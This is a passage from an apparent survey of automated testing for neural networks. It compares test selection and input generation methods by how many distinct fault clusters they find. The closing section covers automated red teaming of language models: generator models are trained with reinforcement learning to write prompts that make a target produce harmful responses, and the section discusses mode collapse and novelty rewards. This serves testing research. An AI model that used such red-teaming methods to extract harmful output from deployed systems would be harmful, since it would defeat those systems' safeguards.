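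For very small changes, the tester can estimate the new margin without running the network again, because the gradient of the margin gives the rate at which it moves as each pixel changes. The tester can also use the gradient to compute the most damaging small change directly, as standard adversarial attacks do. The estimate is reliable only close to the original picture. A rotation alters too many pixels, so the tester has to run the network on the rotated picture.

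In one experiment, they generated 28 small distortions and 28 natural changes, such as shifts, blur and shearing, for each test image and ranked them from most to least promising with every measure. The rankings by diversity measures agreed only weakly with the ranking by loss when the changes were small, and agreed better when the changes were large. In a second experiment, they altered each image for up to five rounds, keeping the best-ranked version each time. With small distortions, the directed scores consistently led to misclassifications, while the diversity measures produced hardly any. The directed scores also did better with natural changes.

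Some of that advantage comes from the set-up. With small distortions, a method that uses gradients can compute the worst change, while the others had to choose among 140 random samples. But the directed scores that don't use gradients also relied on samples, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

A larger limitation is that Wang and colleagues count misclassifications, not distinct faults. If every misclassification is equally valuable, a score that measures closeness to misclassification should win almost by definition. But if ten failures with one cause are worth little more than one, a high count could be misleading, because a method that always takes the shortest route to an error may keep finding the same fault. They also compared their score only with other measures calculated for one altered image at a time, such as how far its activations have moved from the original's. They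 did not test geometric diversity, which is calculated for a whole set.

### Fifteen ways to choose tests

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison and counted clusters as well as errors. They tested 15 selection methods on 13 networks, using handwritten digits, steering images, Android apps and film reviews. Some test pools held only ordinary data, while in others half the inputs came from a shifted source, such as corrupted images, adversarial inputs or apps from a later year. Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs from each pool.

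Ten of the methods work in all 30 settings. The other five need a classifier's confidence values, so they do not apply to the eight steering settings. That gives 10 × 4 × 30 + 5 × 4 × 22 = 1,640 scenarios.

The same split makes the published averages easy to misread. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), which picks the inputs whose activations are most surprising given the training data, averages 10.16 clusters, and geometric diversity averages 3.95, a ratio of 2.6. But the DSA average covers only the 22 classification settings, while the geometric diversity average covers all 30. Over the same 22 settings, geometric diversity averages 2.73 clusters and the ratio is 3.7. Geometric diversity did no better there than random choice, which averages about 2.74.

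The results differ greatly between kinds of data, which averages over all the settings don't show. The following table gives the mean number of clusters per selected set, calculated from the published results. It leaves out one malware setting because several methods there have more clusters than mispredictions, which is impossible.

| Method | Digits (7 settings) | Malware (6) | Film reviews (8) | Steering (8) |
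|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Neuron coverage | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| Gini (uncertainty) | 12.0 | 7.1 | 2.7 | – |
| DSA | 11.8 | 17.7 | 2.3 | – |
| DAT | 2.6 | 1.1 | 7.1 | – |

Gini picks the inputs on which the network is least confident. It scores each input as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, so a prediction split 50/50 between two classes scores 0.5 and one split 99/1 scores 0.02. DAT (distribution-aware test selection) picks the most uncertain of the inputs that resemble the training data and a random sample of those that don't.

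Geometric diversity performs close to random choice in every column. Gini and DSA, the two methods that aim at likely errors, are far ahead on digits and malware. Neuron coverage is the best method for steering but nearly useless on film reviews, where high neuron activity apparently does not indicate errors. Steering is the only task where a coverage measure is clearly useful, and Zhang and colleagues recommend neuron coverage for networks that output a number.

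DSA's success is consistent with the correlations of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in which distance-based surprise coverage never had a significant link with faults, because the two use the same formula differently. A test set scores higher on surprise coverage when it includes every level of surprise, even low ones, whereas DSA selects only the most surprising inputs. These tend to lie near the decision boundary, where the network is more likely to be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues say this is why DSA finds so many errors.

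DSA found the most faults, but retraining on its choices lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average over the classification settings, the worst result of all 15 methods. Retraining on geometric diversity's choices raised accuracy by 4.31 points. Two malware settings, with losses of 23 and 28 points, cause DSA's negative average. Without them, its choices would have raised accuracy by about 2.3 points, which is still a weak result.

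### 119 errors in two or three clusters

The film review results best show what an error count can leave out. One of the networks, a small Transformer (a type of network common in language processing), labels reviews as positive or negative. The left half of this table shows averages over sets of 50 to 200 reviews, and the right half shows averages over sets of 500 to 1,000.

| Method | Errors, small sets | Clusters | Errors, large sets | Clusters |
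|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.0 | 3.75 | 109.3 | 2.83 |
| Geometric diversity | 23.0 | 3.00 | 114.3 | 2.50 |
| Gini | 62.75 | 3.00 | 356.2 | 2.33 |
| DSA | 118.75 | 2.50 | 610.2 | 2.67 |
| DAT | 31.0 | 7.50 | 193.3 | 16.67 |

The small sets contain 125 reviews on average, and 95% of those DSA chose caused errors. DSA ranks first by a wide margin on number of errors, but its 118.75 errors form only 2.5 clusters, while DAT's 31 errors form 7.5. With six times as many reviews, DSA found five times as many errors but practically no new clusters, so a tester who read all 610 errors would learn about only two or three kinds of mistake.

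Those kinds of fault may be very broad. DSA's count is 2 in five of the eight film-review settings, so the clusters might be little more than false positives and false negatives.

DAT's result is harder to explain. Choosing only uncertain inputs gives about three clusters and choosing only at random gives three or four, but DAT, which mixes the two, gives 7.5. DAT draws its random inputs only from reviews unlike the training data, which may account for the extra clusters. Zhang and colleagues do not examine this, and the table by kind of data gives no reason to expect the same result from DAT on other kinds of data.

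In the right half, the count for random choice fell from 3.75 clusters to 2.83 when the sets grew sixfold. If the clusters had been fixed in advance, more errors should have fallen into at least as many of them. The drop suggests that Zhang and colleagues clustered the errors of each selected set separately, which affects how to read all of these counts. Their other numbers also suggest this. On the ordinary digits, for example, neuron coverage found two errors for one network but no clusters, which is the result a density-based algorithm gives for two isolated points.

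Separate clustering penalises any method that finds few errors. In the classification settings, geometric diversity and random choice each found about 16 errors per set, while DSA found 105. DSA's lead on digits and malware could therefore come partly from having enough errors to form clusters. This doesn't apply in the same way to the film reviews, where DSA's many errors formed fewer clusters than random choice's 18 errors did.

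In the published tables, two film-review settings also have identical rows of cluster counts, which looks like a copying mistake, and one steering entry is a negative number of clusters. Without the doubtful classification settings, geometric diversity does about as well as random choice on average, and DSA does far better than both.

### Judging methods by clusters fixed in advance

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues avoid the problem of separate clustering by reusing the Aghababaeyan procedure, which builds the fault clusters beforehand from all of a network's errors. Their three networks have 319 clusters on CIFAR-10, 690 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 5,801 on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

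The paper's own method, CAFD, is directed. It trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the network's training images to predict whether the network will misclassify an image. The regression's inputs include the network's outputs, its uncertainty, how strongly the nearest training images support its answer, and a new measure called the concept failure ratio. To calculate this ratio, a separate model that links pictures with words lists the ten concepts that best match each image. The ratio for a concept is the share of training images matching it that the network misclassifies. If 200 training images match "snow" and the network gets 30 of them wrong, the ratio is 0.15.

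CAFD had the highest fault detection rate on every dataset and at every budget from 1% to 12% of the test images. With 500 ImageNet images, its rate was 0.81, so it found about 405 different fault clusters, compared with 380 for Gini and 330 for RTS. RTS was the only competitor that deliberately combined uncertainty with diversity, and it never beat Gini on any dataset or budget. It also took 29 hours to rank the ImageNet test images, while CAFD took 14 minutes.

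Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report improvements that sound larger than these figures because they express each one as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. On CIFAR-10 with 100 images, CAFD scored 0.75 and the next best method 0.68, which means 75 clusters instead of 68. The reported improvement is 22%, because the gain of 0.07 is 22% of the 0.32 by which the next best method fell short of a perfect score.

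The comparison leaves out the two baselines that would matter most here, random selection and a method based on geometric diversity. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues excluded DeepGD, which combines geometric diversity with uncertainty, because it scales badly to large datasets. They excluded surprise measures such as DSA because earlier work had found them ineffective, but in Zhang and colleagues' results, DSA found the most clusters of any method on the classifiers. RTS's poor results are evidence against one particular mixture, but not against diversity in general.

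### Errors first, variety second

The number of errors in a set, relative to the number of clusters available, explains much of the disagreement. Gini's 500 ImageNet images hit 380 of 5,801 clusters. Although Gini does not try to choose varied images, at least three in four of its choices exposed a new kind of error, so perfect variety could have added at most 120 clusters. At 6,000 images, Gini hit only about half of the clusters, so redundancy could matter more. In the film reviews, redundancy dominated from the start because over a hundred errors shared two or three clusters.

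This also helps to reconcile the two results for geometric diversity, which measures how spread out the whole test set is, including inputs that the network gets right. If a network gets 90% of its inputs right, nine-tenths of that variety is among tests that reveal no faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that more diverse random sets had a slight advantage, which is compatible with Zhang and colleagues finding no advantage when they selected for diversity, particularly since the two studies counted clusters differently and only one went beyond natural images.

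Wang and colleagues' argument for directed testing is good advice for finding errors, and on most of the classifiers that Zhang's group tested, finding more errors also meant finding more clusters. The argument is weaker for a network with many errors of few kinds. There it helps to choose diverse inputs from among those likely to cause errors, as DeepGD and RTS try to do. None of these studies compares such a method with random choice, geometric diversity and DSA on one fixed set of clusters formed from features that none of the methods uses.

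## Do test generators keep returning to the same failures?

Most of the experiments above chose tests from a fixed pool. A generator makes its own inputs, usually building each new one from earlier inputs that scored well, so if the early successes are alike, the later ones probably will be too. Researchers have observed generators producing similar failures repeatedly and have built several kinds of search that explore more widely. These searches usually find more kinds of failure, but studies often compare searches on the same quality that the best-performing one was designed to improve.

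### How a search gets stuck

A typical generator scores each input by how close it is to failing, changes the input slightly, and keeps the change if the score improves. Failing inputs often fill solid regions, so once the generator finds a failure, small changes to that input usually produce another. Suppose that 90 of every 100 small changes to a misclassified thin 5 produce another failure, but only one in 100 changes to a correctly classified digit does. A generator designed only to maximize the number of failures should keep altering the thin 5.

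The score also makes it hard to reach a different failure region. To get there, a generator usually has to pass through inputs that the network handles correctly, all of which score worse than the failure already found. A search that always keeps the better of two inputs rejects them. Genetic search keeps a population of inputs, mutates the best ones and sometimes combines two. This helps at first, but after enough generations most of the population may descend from one strong input.

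Duan and colleagues point out that the seeds also limit how much variety a generator can produce by altering pixels. Brightening an upright 5 gives another upright 5, so if no seed is slanted, the generator will never test a slanted 5.

### A genetic search that replayed old crashes

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case of a search getting stuck. They tested agents trained by trial and error to park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright, and drive a small car along a track in the DonkeyCar simulator. Simulator runs are slow, so they used a surrogate, a fast model that predicts whether the agent will fail a test. The surrogate learned from the agent's training log how the agent and its surroundings behave from one moment to the next. For a new road, it predicts several possible drives and averages their predicted chances of failure. Each method could run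 only 50 tests in the simulator itself.

They combined the surrogate with different ways of proposing tests. Ranking draws 3,000 random setups, scores them and runs the 50 with the highest scores. Genetic search starts from failures recorded in the training log and mutates them to raise their scores.

On the driving task, genetic search averaged 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact replays of roads already recorded as failures. The other 3.8 fell into an average of 1.1 clusters of driving behaviour. Ranking with the same surrogate found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. Earlier evaluations of such tools counted replays as failures, and by that count genetic search would have ranked higher.

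Xu and colleagues suggest that their surrogate was too accurate for this kind of search. It may have identified the dense failure region around a known road so well that the search stayed there, while a worse surrogate's noisier scores might have pushed the search out by accident. They did not test this explanation, and their results for the other surrogates only partly support it. In the table below, a prediction quality of 1 means the surrogate ranks every failing road above every passing one, and random ranking would score about 0.12.

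| Surrogate | Prediction quality | New failures, genetic search | New failures, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.39 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Polynomial model | 0.26 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Kriging (statistical interpolation) | 0.24 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Radial basis network | 0.24 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Neural classifier | 0.21 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Neural regressor | 0.20 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

The two least accurate surrogates found the most new failures with genetic search, as the explanation predicts. But the three in the middle, which are also less accurate than DreamTest, found fewer than it did. None of the differences from DreamTest with genetic search was statistically significant. A simpler explanation may be that the surrogate learns from the same log that supplies the seeds. If it scores recorded failures very highly and no mutant scores higher, the search returns the seed unchanged.

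Starting from known failures is sometimes useful. On the parking task, hill climbing, which improves one recorded failure step by step, found 14.5 new failures with DreamTest, while genetic search found 10.1 and ranking found 6.6. This may be because parking failures are rare. The trained agent failed about 1.4% of the parking setups, so a random pool of 3,000 would contain about 42 failures, fewer than the 50 tests that ranking has to choose. On the driving task, the trained agent failed 12.8% of the roads, so a pool of the same size would contain about 384 failures.

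### Rewarding distance from earlier finds

An obvious remedy is to score inputs higher when they differ from those already found. DeepJanus, an earlier tool by Riccio and Tonella, searches for pairs of similar inputs in which the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. Each pair marks a point on the decision boundary. DeepJanus's score also rewards Euclidean distance between solutions, so if two new roads are equally likely to make the car leave its lane, the one further from earlier solutions scores higher.

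INDAGO-Nexus, the tool that Bartlett and colleagues built for testing trained agents, treats failure and distance as separate goals:

1. It starts with setups on which the agent failed during training.
2. It scores each setup on its predicted chance of failure and on its average distance from the tests already in an archive.
3. It mutates and combines setups, favouring those that no other setup beats on both goals.
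4. When the best setups stop improving, it adds one of them to the archive and starts again.

Each new archive entry lowers the distance score of similar setups, so the next round is less likely to end in the same place.

On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than the older generator it builds on (a median of 10 instead of 14.5), but they formed 7 clusters instead of 5. The median entropy of the starting conditions was 64, compared with 0 for the older generator. On the driving task, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 clusters instead of 3, although the results varied widely between runs. On the humanoid task, both tools found just one cluster, and INDAGO-Nexus found one failure instead of two.

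The distance goal did not help on its own. On the parking task, when INDAGO-Nexus archived the setup with the highest predicted chance of failure, it found a median of seven failures in only three or four clusters, worse than the older tool. It did better only when it archived a setup that balanced predicted failure and distance. On the driving task, the same choice mostly affected the number of failures. In one configuration, archiving the likeliest failure gave 50 failures in six clusters, while archiving the balanced setup gave 30 in five, so the extra 20 failures added at most one new kind.

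Distance rewards can also favour setups that all lead to one kind of crash. Two parking setups can be far apart because different spaces are occupied, yet the agent may hit the same kerb in both.

### Keeping the best input in every cell

DeepHyperion, the generator built by Zohdinasab and colleagues, avoids rewarding distance by changing which inputs compete with each other. It uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm for quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found in each cell of a map instead of one overall best. The search works as follows:

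1. The tester chooses the features that form the axes of the map, such as the boldness and rotation of a digit.
2. DeepHyperion measures the features of a pool of seeds, picks a varied starting set whose cells are far apart, and places each seed in its cell.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a small change to a copy of the input there, for instance by moving a control point on the curve that forms the digit.
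4. It runs the network on the new input and measures its features to find its cell.
5. If the cell is empty, the new input goes in. If the cell is full, only the input closer to failing, or failing more badly, stays.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the time runs out.

For digits, the score is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class. For example, a 5 with a confidence of 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6" scores 0.50. A negative score means the network has misclassified the picture, so the tester looks for low scores. For roads, the score is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane during the drive. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts 1.5 metres from the middle scores 0.5, and one that drifts 2.3 metres scores −0.3, which means it has left the lane.

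Suppose the search mutates a thin 5 that scores 0.10 and gets a slightly bolder 5 that scores 0.60. An ordinary search would discard the bolder 5. MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell is empty, because it competes only with 5s of similar boldness and rotation. The search may later mutate it into an even bolder 5 that fails. The search also picks each cell with equal probability, so it picks a cell where it has already found a hundred failures no more often than one where it has found none.

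The final map can leave out failures because each cell holds only one input. If the network labels one thin upright 5 as a 6 and another as a 3, and both fall in the same cell, the map shows only one of them. The method also depends on hand-chosen features and an input model.

Zohdinasab (2024) later worked on some of these problems in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*. DeepHyperion-CS improves the third step by favouring inputs that have contributed more to exploring the map, instead of picking at random. DeepTheia takes its features from a neural network and changes images with diffusion models, a kind of image generator, so nobody has to design the axes or the input model by hand. DeepAtash searches for many different failures in one cell chosen by the tester, instead of spreading out across the map. This is useful when a system meets an unfamiliar kind of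 input in real use and its developers need examples to retrain it.

### DeepHyperion against two rivals

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and DLFuzz, which changes pixels to try to activate more neurons. They ran each tool on handwritten digits 30 times, for one hour per run. On a simulated car steered by a neural network, they ran DeepHyperion and DeepJanus ten times each, for ten hours per run. They left DLFuzz out of the car test because it can alter single camera images but not the shape of the road. DeepHyperion ran separately for each pair of features, and the table shows the average number of failures per run.

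| System | Tool | Features searched | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion | rotation, boldness | 7,292 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion | discontinuity, boldness | 2,658 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion | rotation, discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | – | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | – | 43 |
| Car | DeepHyperion | lane position, number of turns | 213 |
| Car | DeepHyperion | lane position, steering variation | 183 |
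| Car | DeepHyperion | lane position, sharpest turn | 161 |
| Car | DeepHyperion | number of turns, sharpest turn | 143 |
| Car | DeepHyperion | number of turns, steering variation | 140 |
| Car | DeepJanus | – | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion also led on mapped misbehaviours, the number of cells that contain a failure. On digits, it found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features, and for rotation and boldness it found them in over 250 more cells than the next best tool. On the car, DeepHyperion's best pair had 53.4 failing cells, against about 5.1 for DeepJanus, and DeepHyperion's worst pair had 10.5. All these leads were statistically significant.

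These results show that DeepHyperion reaches more places, but not that DeepJanus kept returning to the same one. DeepJanus's 5.2 failures on the car filled about 5.1 cells, so almost every failure was in a new cell. DeepHyperion's best feature pair averaged about 3.4 failures per failing cell. On digits, the map had at most 25 × 25 = 625 cells, so the 7,292 failures for rotation and boldness averaged at least about 11.7 per cell. DeepHyperion returned to the same cells more often but still covered far more of the map because it found many more failures in the time allowed. DeepJanus may be slow partly because it looks for matched pairs on the decision boundary, which are harder to find than single failures.

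DeepHyperion's failing cells were also farther apart on all three digit maps and on four of the five car maps. This is weaker evidence, because the sparseness score tends to grow with the number of failing cells. DeepHyperion's lead over DLFuzz was small on the map of discontinuity and boldness. DLFuzz's failures probably keep much of the boldness and shape of their seeds, so they can be spread out on the map even if the search explored nothing.

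The set-up gave DeepHyperion an important advantage because each scoring map had the same two axes that DeepHyperion had searched, and its rivals were not trying to spread out along them. Scoring the tools by stroke smoothness, which is not one of DeepHyperion's features, or by fault clusters built in advance might shrink the gap. The experiment also used only 5s as digit seeds. Zohdinasab and colleagues say that other digits gave similar results but do not publish them. A count for one digit can't show whether a generator would keep finding the same confusions across all ten.

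### Covering combinations in a latent space

A generator can also plan its whole set of inputs in advance, so that earlier successes don't influence later choices. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) does this with an idea from ordinary software testing. Faults often depend on a combination of two or three settings, so a test set that includes every such combination should trigger most faults without trying every possible input.

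Suppose a digit can be thin or thick, lean left or right, and have an open or closed loop. There are eight possible digits, but four are enough to include every pair of properties:

| Stroke | Lean | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| thin | left | open |
| thin | right | closed |
| thick | left | closed |
| thick | right | open |

Any two columns of this table, called a covering array, contain all four combinations of their values.

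CIT4DNN applies the idea to the latent space of a generative model instead of to hand-chosen features. The model learns to describe each picture with a few numbers that follow a bell curve. CIT4DNN divides the range of each number into equally probable intervals, builds a covering array of these intervals, picks a point from each row, and decodes it into a picture.

For MNIST, the model has nine useful latent numbers. The researchers used 20 intervals for each and covered every combination of intervals for any three numbers. There are 84 ways to choose three numbers and 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 672,000 in all. Each picture covers 84 of these, so covering them all takes at least 8,000 pictures. The published array for ordinary inputs uses 14,658, while covering every combination of intervals across all nine numbers would take 512 billion.

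CIT4DNN can also target rare inputs, which lie far from the centre of the latent space. It restricts the covering array to a thin outer shell. If the point it picks from a row falls outside the shell, a constraint solver finds another point within both the row's intervals and the shell.

Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS on the kind of map DeepHyperion uses, with two of three features (boldness, rotation and discontinuity) as the axes. DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour, while CIT4DNN took less than two minutes. Over ten repetitions, CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare digits together filled significantly more cells for every pair of features and were farther apart. CIT4DNN had not searched along these axes, so this was a harder test than the one DeepHyperion had passed.

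But the comparison counts all inputs, including digits that the network classifies correctly, so a set can fill the map and still contain only one kind of failure. DeepHyperion-CS also had to cover all ten digits in its hour, or about six minutes each if they got equal time.

Dola and colleagues counted failures separately for ordinary and rare inputs, treating every disagreement between two networks as a failure. On MNIST, the networks disagreed on 768 of 14,658 ordinary inputs (5%) and 3,145 of 16,073 rare ones (20%). On Fashion-MNIST, the share rose only from 24% for ordinary inputs to 27% for rare ones. These raw counts show that the networks fail more often on rare digits, but not that the failures differ from each other.

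### Moving towards every other class

Duan and colleagues' generator, LATTE, moves each seed a set distance through the latent space towards images of other classes. They compared it with CIT4DNN and with SINVAD, an older tool that searches a latent space step by step, guided by the network's responses. Each tool generated 10,000 images per dataset. The table shows how many made two networks disagree.

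| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

CIT4DNN's failure rates here, 7% on MNIST and 27% on Fashion-MNIST, are close to the 5% and 24% that Dola and colleagues found. This suggests that Duan and colleagues ran CIT4DNN properly, although it is not an independent check because Matthew Dwyer co-authored both papers.

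LATTE also found the largest number of different pairs of conflicting labels, even when the samples of failures were the same size. SINVAD's disagreements were concentrated in a few pairs. Duan and colleagues explain that a search that follows the boundary tends to keep finding the same wrong labels after reaching it, whereas LATTE approaches the boundary from many directions.

They also compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry on single networks, counting a failure whenever the label changed from the seed's. Mimicry repeatedly refines each image towards a boundary with another class. For LeNet-4 on MNIST, LATTE found 2,982 failures, Mimicry 2,451 and SINVAD 322. Across the six networks, SINVAD found a failure for only 29% to 44% of the seeds, while the other two found one for nearly all of them. LATTE also produced the most distinct wrong labels per seed, on average, for every network.

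That lead comes partly from LATTE's design. LATTE targets the classes evenly, so it pushes every 8 towards each of the nine other digits, and the measure counts how many different wrong digits result. A tool designed this way should do well on that measure, just as DeepHyperion does well on its own map.

The failure counts also appear inconsistent. The main comparison lists 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 with the standard settings, but the text on a later experiment gives more than 4,300 for what seems to be the same set-up. That difference is larger than LATTE's 561-failure lead over Mimicry on that network. LATTE's lead over SINVAD is far too large for the discrepancy to matter.

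### Two hundred crashes, twelve patterns

Even a search that explores widely can find the same failure many times, so some tools remove duplicates afterwards. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) does this in tests of a self-driving car on a simulated two-lane highway, where the generator controls another car and tries to cause a crash.

The test generator first trains the other car by trial and error to provoke crashes, always starting it at 25 metres per second in a narrow range of positions. A genetic search then replays the manoeuvres that worked from new starting positions, lanes and speeds, and the tested car reacts afresh each time. The search rejects any candidate whose starting conditions are nearly the same as those of an earlier one.

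After the search, Dynasto compares the crashes by the relative positions and speeds of the cars over the last eight time steps, and treats two crashes as duplicates if these are close enough. The researchers set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. About 200 unique failures remained for each of the two driving systems they tested.

Dynasto then grouped the remaining crashes by what had happened. It turns each drive into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in", "the other car brakes" and "crash". The distance between two drives is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. A clustering algorithm groups drives that are close together. For each system, the 200 failures formed about 12 patterns, with an average of about 17 crashes per pattern. The patterns included changing lanes into a neighbouring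 car, failing to brake for a slowing car, and cutting in too closely ahead of another car.

Even twelve may be too many, because the sequence has an entry for every time step, including those in which nothing happens. If the other car cuts in and brakes two steps later in one drive but six steps later in another, the sequences differ by four entries, although the manoeuvre is the same. The researchers adjusted the clustering to match about 100 labelled scenarios in seven groups, which should limit the splitting of one manoeuvre into several clusters but may not prevent it.

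Dynasto's experiments also show that fixed starting conditions limited the search. With the same total of 4,000 simulated drives, adding the second step produced 60% to 70% more valid failures and about 50% more patterns than training the other car alone. When the researchers replaced the second step's genetic search with random choices, they found fewer failures, but the number of patterns fell by only about a tenth, which was not a significant difference. So most of the extra variety probably came from letting the starting conditions change, and the genetic search mainly added more failures.

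### Variety from invalid inputs

A generator can also look diverse because it has stopped making sensible inputs. Counting filled cells doesn't check whether the inputs are valid, so a search can fill a map's row for the boldest digits with blobs that nobody would call digits. Riccio and Tonella found that generators produce invalid inputs, as well as valid ones that no longer have their seed's label. A 5 that has turned into a 6 can fill an empty cell and raise the diversity score, even though the network correctly labels it a 6.

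DeepHyperion changes the curves of a digit instead of its pixels and keeps their control points inside the picture. These rules keep the digit well formed, but a 5 can still come to look like another digit. Zohdinasab and colleagues observe that some bold 5s are hard to recognise because part of the figure closes into a circle, so they could pass for a 6 or a 9. They don't describe having people check whether the failing 5s were still 5s, so some of the failing cells may hold inputs that the network classified correctly.

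Generative models are supposed to help because they learn what real pictures look like. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the paper on SINVAD, reports that the tool's latent space matches human judgements of realism well. This is less likely to hold at the edges of the space, where the model has seen few examples. CIT4DNN takes its rare digits from a shell that should contain about 0.01% of the data, or about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Dola and colleagues measured realism with three standard scores, but only for CIT4DNN's ordinary inputs. Realism matters more for the rare digits, because they fail four times as often and fill the most cells.

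LATTE lets the tester set how far each seed moves, which shows the trade-off between failures and validity. Duan and colleagues divided the path from a seed to an image of another class into ten steps and tried moves of one to five steps. Longer moves produced more failures, but the gains levelled off after three or four steps while the images kept getting further from their seeds. On LeNet-5, the distance between the features of the seed and the generated image rose from 0.11 at three steps to about 0.29 at five. Duan and colleagues chose three steps as the standard setting. At that setting, LATTE's images were closer to their seeds than SINVAD's or Mimicry's, so its lead over those tools on single networks does not come from moving further from the seeds.

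The LATTE paper did not compare the two tools' drift in its tests with two networks, so its comparison with CIT4DNN lacks this check. The two SVHN networks had accuracies of 96.2% and 95.6%. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they could disagree on at most 8.2% of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 50% of LATTE's images. Some of that increase must come from real mistakes, which a good generator is meant to find. But an image made by moving an 8 part of the way to a 9 may also be ambiguous to a person, and then neither network has made a mistake.

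In driving, a crash is invalid if no driver could have avoided it. Dynasto calculates a safe following distance from the two cars' speeds, assuming both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and discards the crash if the other car cuts in or brakes closer than that. For example, if the tested car is doing 25 metres per second and the car ahead 20, the difference in braking distance is (25² − 20²) / 10 = 22.5 metres. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds 5 metres and a fixed margin adds another 5, making 32.5 metres. Dynasto also discards crashes in which the other car accelerates into the back of the tested car.

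The rules improved the search as well as the counting. The other car found fewer valid failures than a simple genetic search over fixed manoeuvres when it was rewarded for any crash, but more when it earned the full reward only for valid crashes. The rules may be too strict, though, because they discard any crash that follows an unsafe move by the other car, even if the tested car recovered from that move and then caused the crash by itself.

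## Does automated testing of language models converge on a few kinds of failure?

Automated testing of language models often converges on a few kinds of failure, at least when researchers reward the test generator only for causing failures. In this work, which researchers call red teaming, the inputs are prompts, and the failures are responses that the model should not have given, such as insults or help with a crime. Researchers say that a prompt "succeeds" when it causes a failure.

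### How one model tests another

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, describe the usual set-up. A generator, itself a language model, writes a prompt, the model under test (the target) responds, and a classifier scores how harmful the response is. The simplest method is to ask an ordinary language model for test prompts, perhaps showing it a few earlier successes. A stronger method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. Researchers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the generator's original way of writing, because otherwise it may produce gibberish.

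Suppose the generator could write three prompts that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. It gets the highest average by never writing the third, and repeating the first scores as well as alternating between the first two. Hong and colleagues point out that training also makes a successful prompt more likely, so the generator repeats it and is rewarded again, while the reward includes no bonus for trying new prompts. The result is mode collapse, in which a model's output shrinks to a few patterns. Penalising the generator more heavily for drifting from its original style keeps its prompts more varied, but it then finds fewer failures.

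Several recent studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares prompts written for the same request. If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a training signal of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If 15 of 16 succeed, each success gets only 0.3 and the one failure gets −3.9. Once one pattern nearly always works, GRPO therefore heavily penalises an unusual prompt that fails.

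In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a generator and its target in turns. The generator found many failures, but its variety tended to collapse, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

### Measuring variety in text

Self-BLEU measures repetition in a set of texts by checking how many of each text's word sequences also occur in the others. A score of 1 means the texts are copies, and a score near 0 means they share almost no wording. The score depends on the length of the sequences. For example, "describe the tallest building in Paris" and "describe the tallest building in Rome" share five of their six single words (83%) but only one of their two five-word sequences (50%). Hong and colleagues average over sequences of two to five words, while *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses single words, so their scores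 can't be compared.

Self-BLEU also misses paraphrases. "Which Parisian tower rises highest?" shares no words with the first example but asks almost the same thing. Researchers therefore also use sentence embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *OpenRT* (2026), a testing toolkit, defines diversity as the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of successful prompts.

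Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of variety. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that the distance between two prompts depends partly on what they request. Two prompts about different subjects can be far apart even if they use the same approach. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that varied embeddings don't guarantee variety in the style of the prompts or the type of harm.

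Another option is to sort the failures into named categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, sorts confirmed failures by consequence, by method and by where the harmful instruction was hidden. It then computes the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two failures picked at random belong to different categories. The index is 0.75 if 100 failures fall evenly into four categories, and 0.06 if 97 are in one category and the other three have one each. The index is easy to interpret, but rare categories barely change it, and it can't detect a kind of failure that nobody has listed.

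### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues added novelty to their generator's reward. The reward was higher for a prompt with a low Self-BLEU score against all earlier prompts and for one whose embedding was unlike theirs. They also rewarded randomness in the generator's writing. In one experiment, the generator added a few words to the start of a film review, and the target, a small early model called GPT-2, continued the text. The novelty rewards produced about as many toxic responses as training that rewarded only success, from much more varied prompts. Rewarding variety in the target's responses, rather than in the prompts, did not make the prompts more varied.

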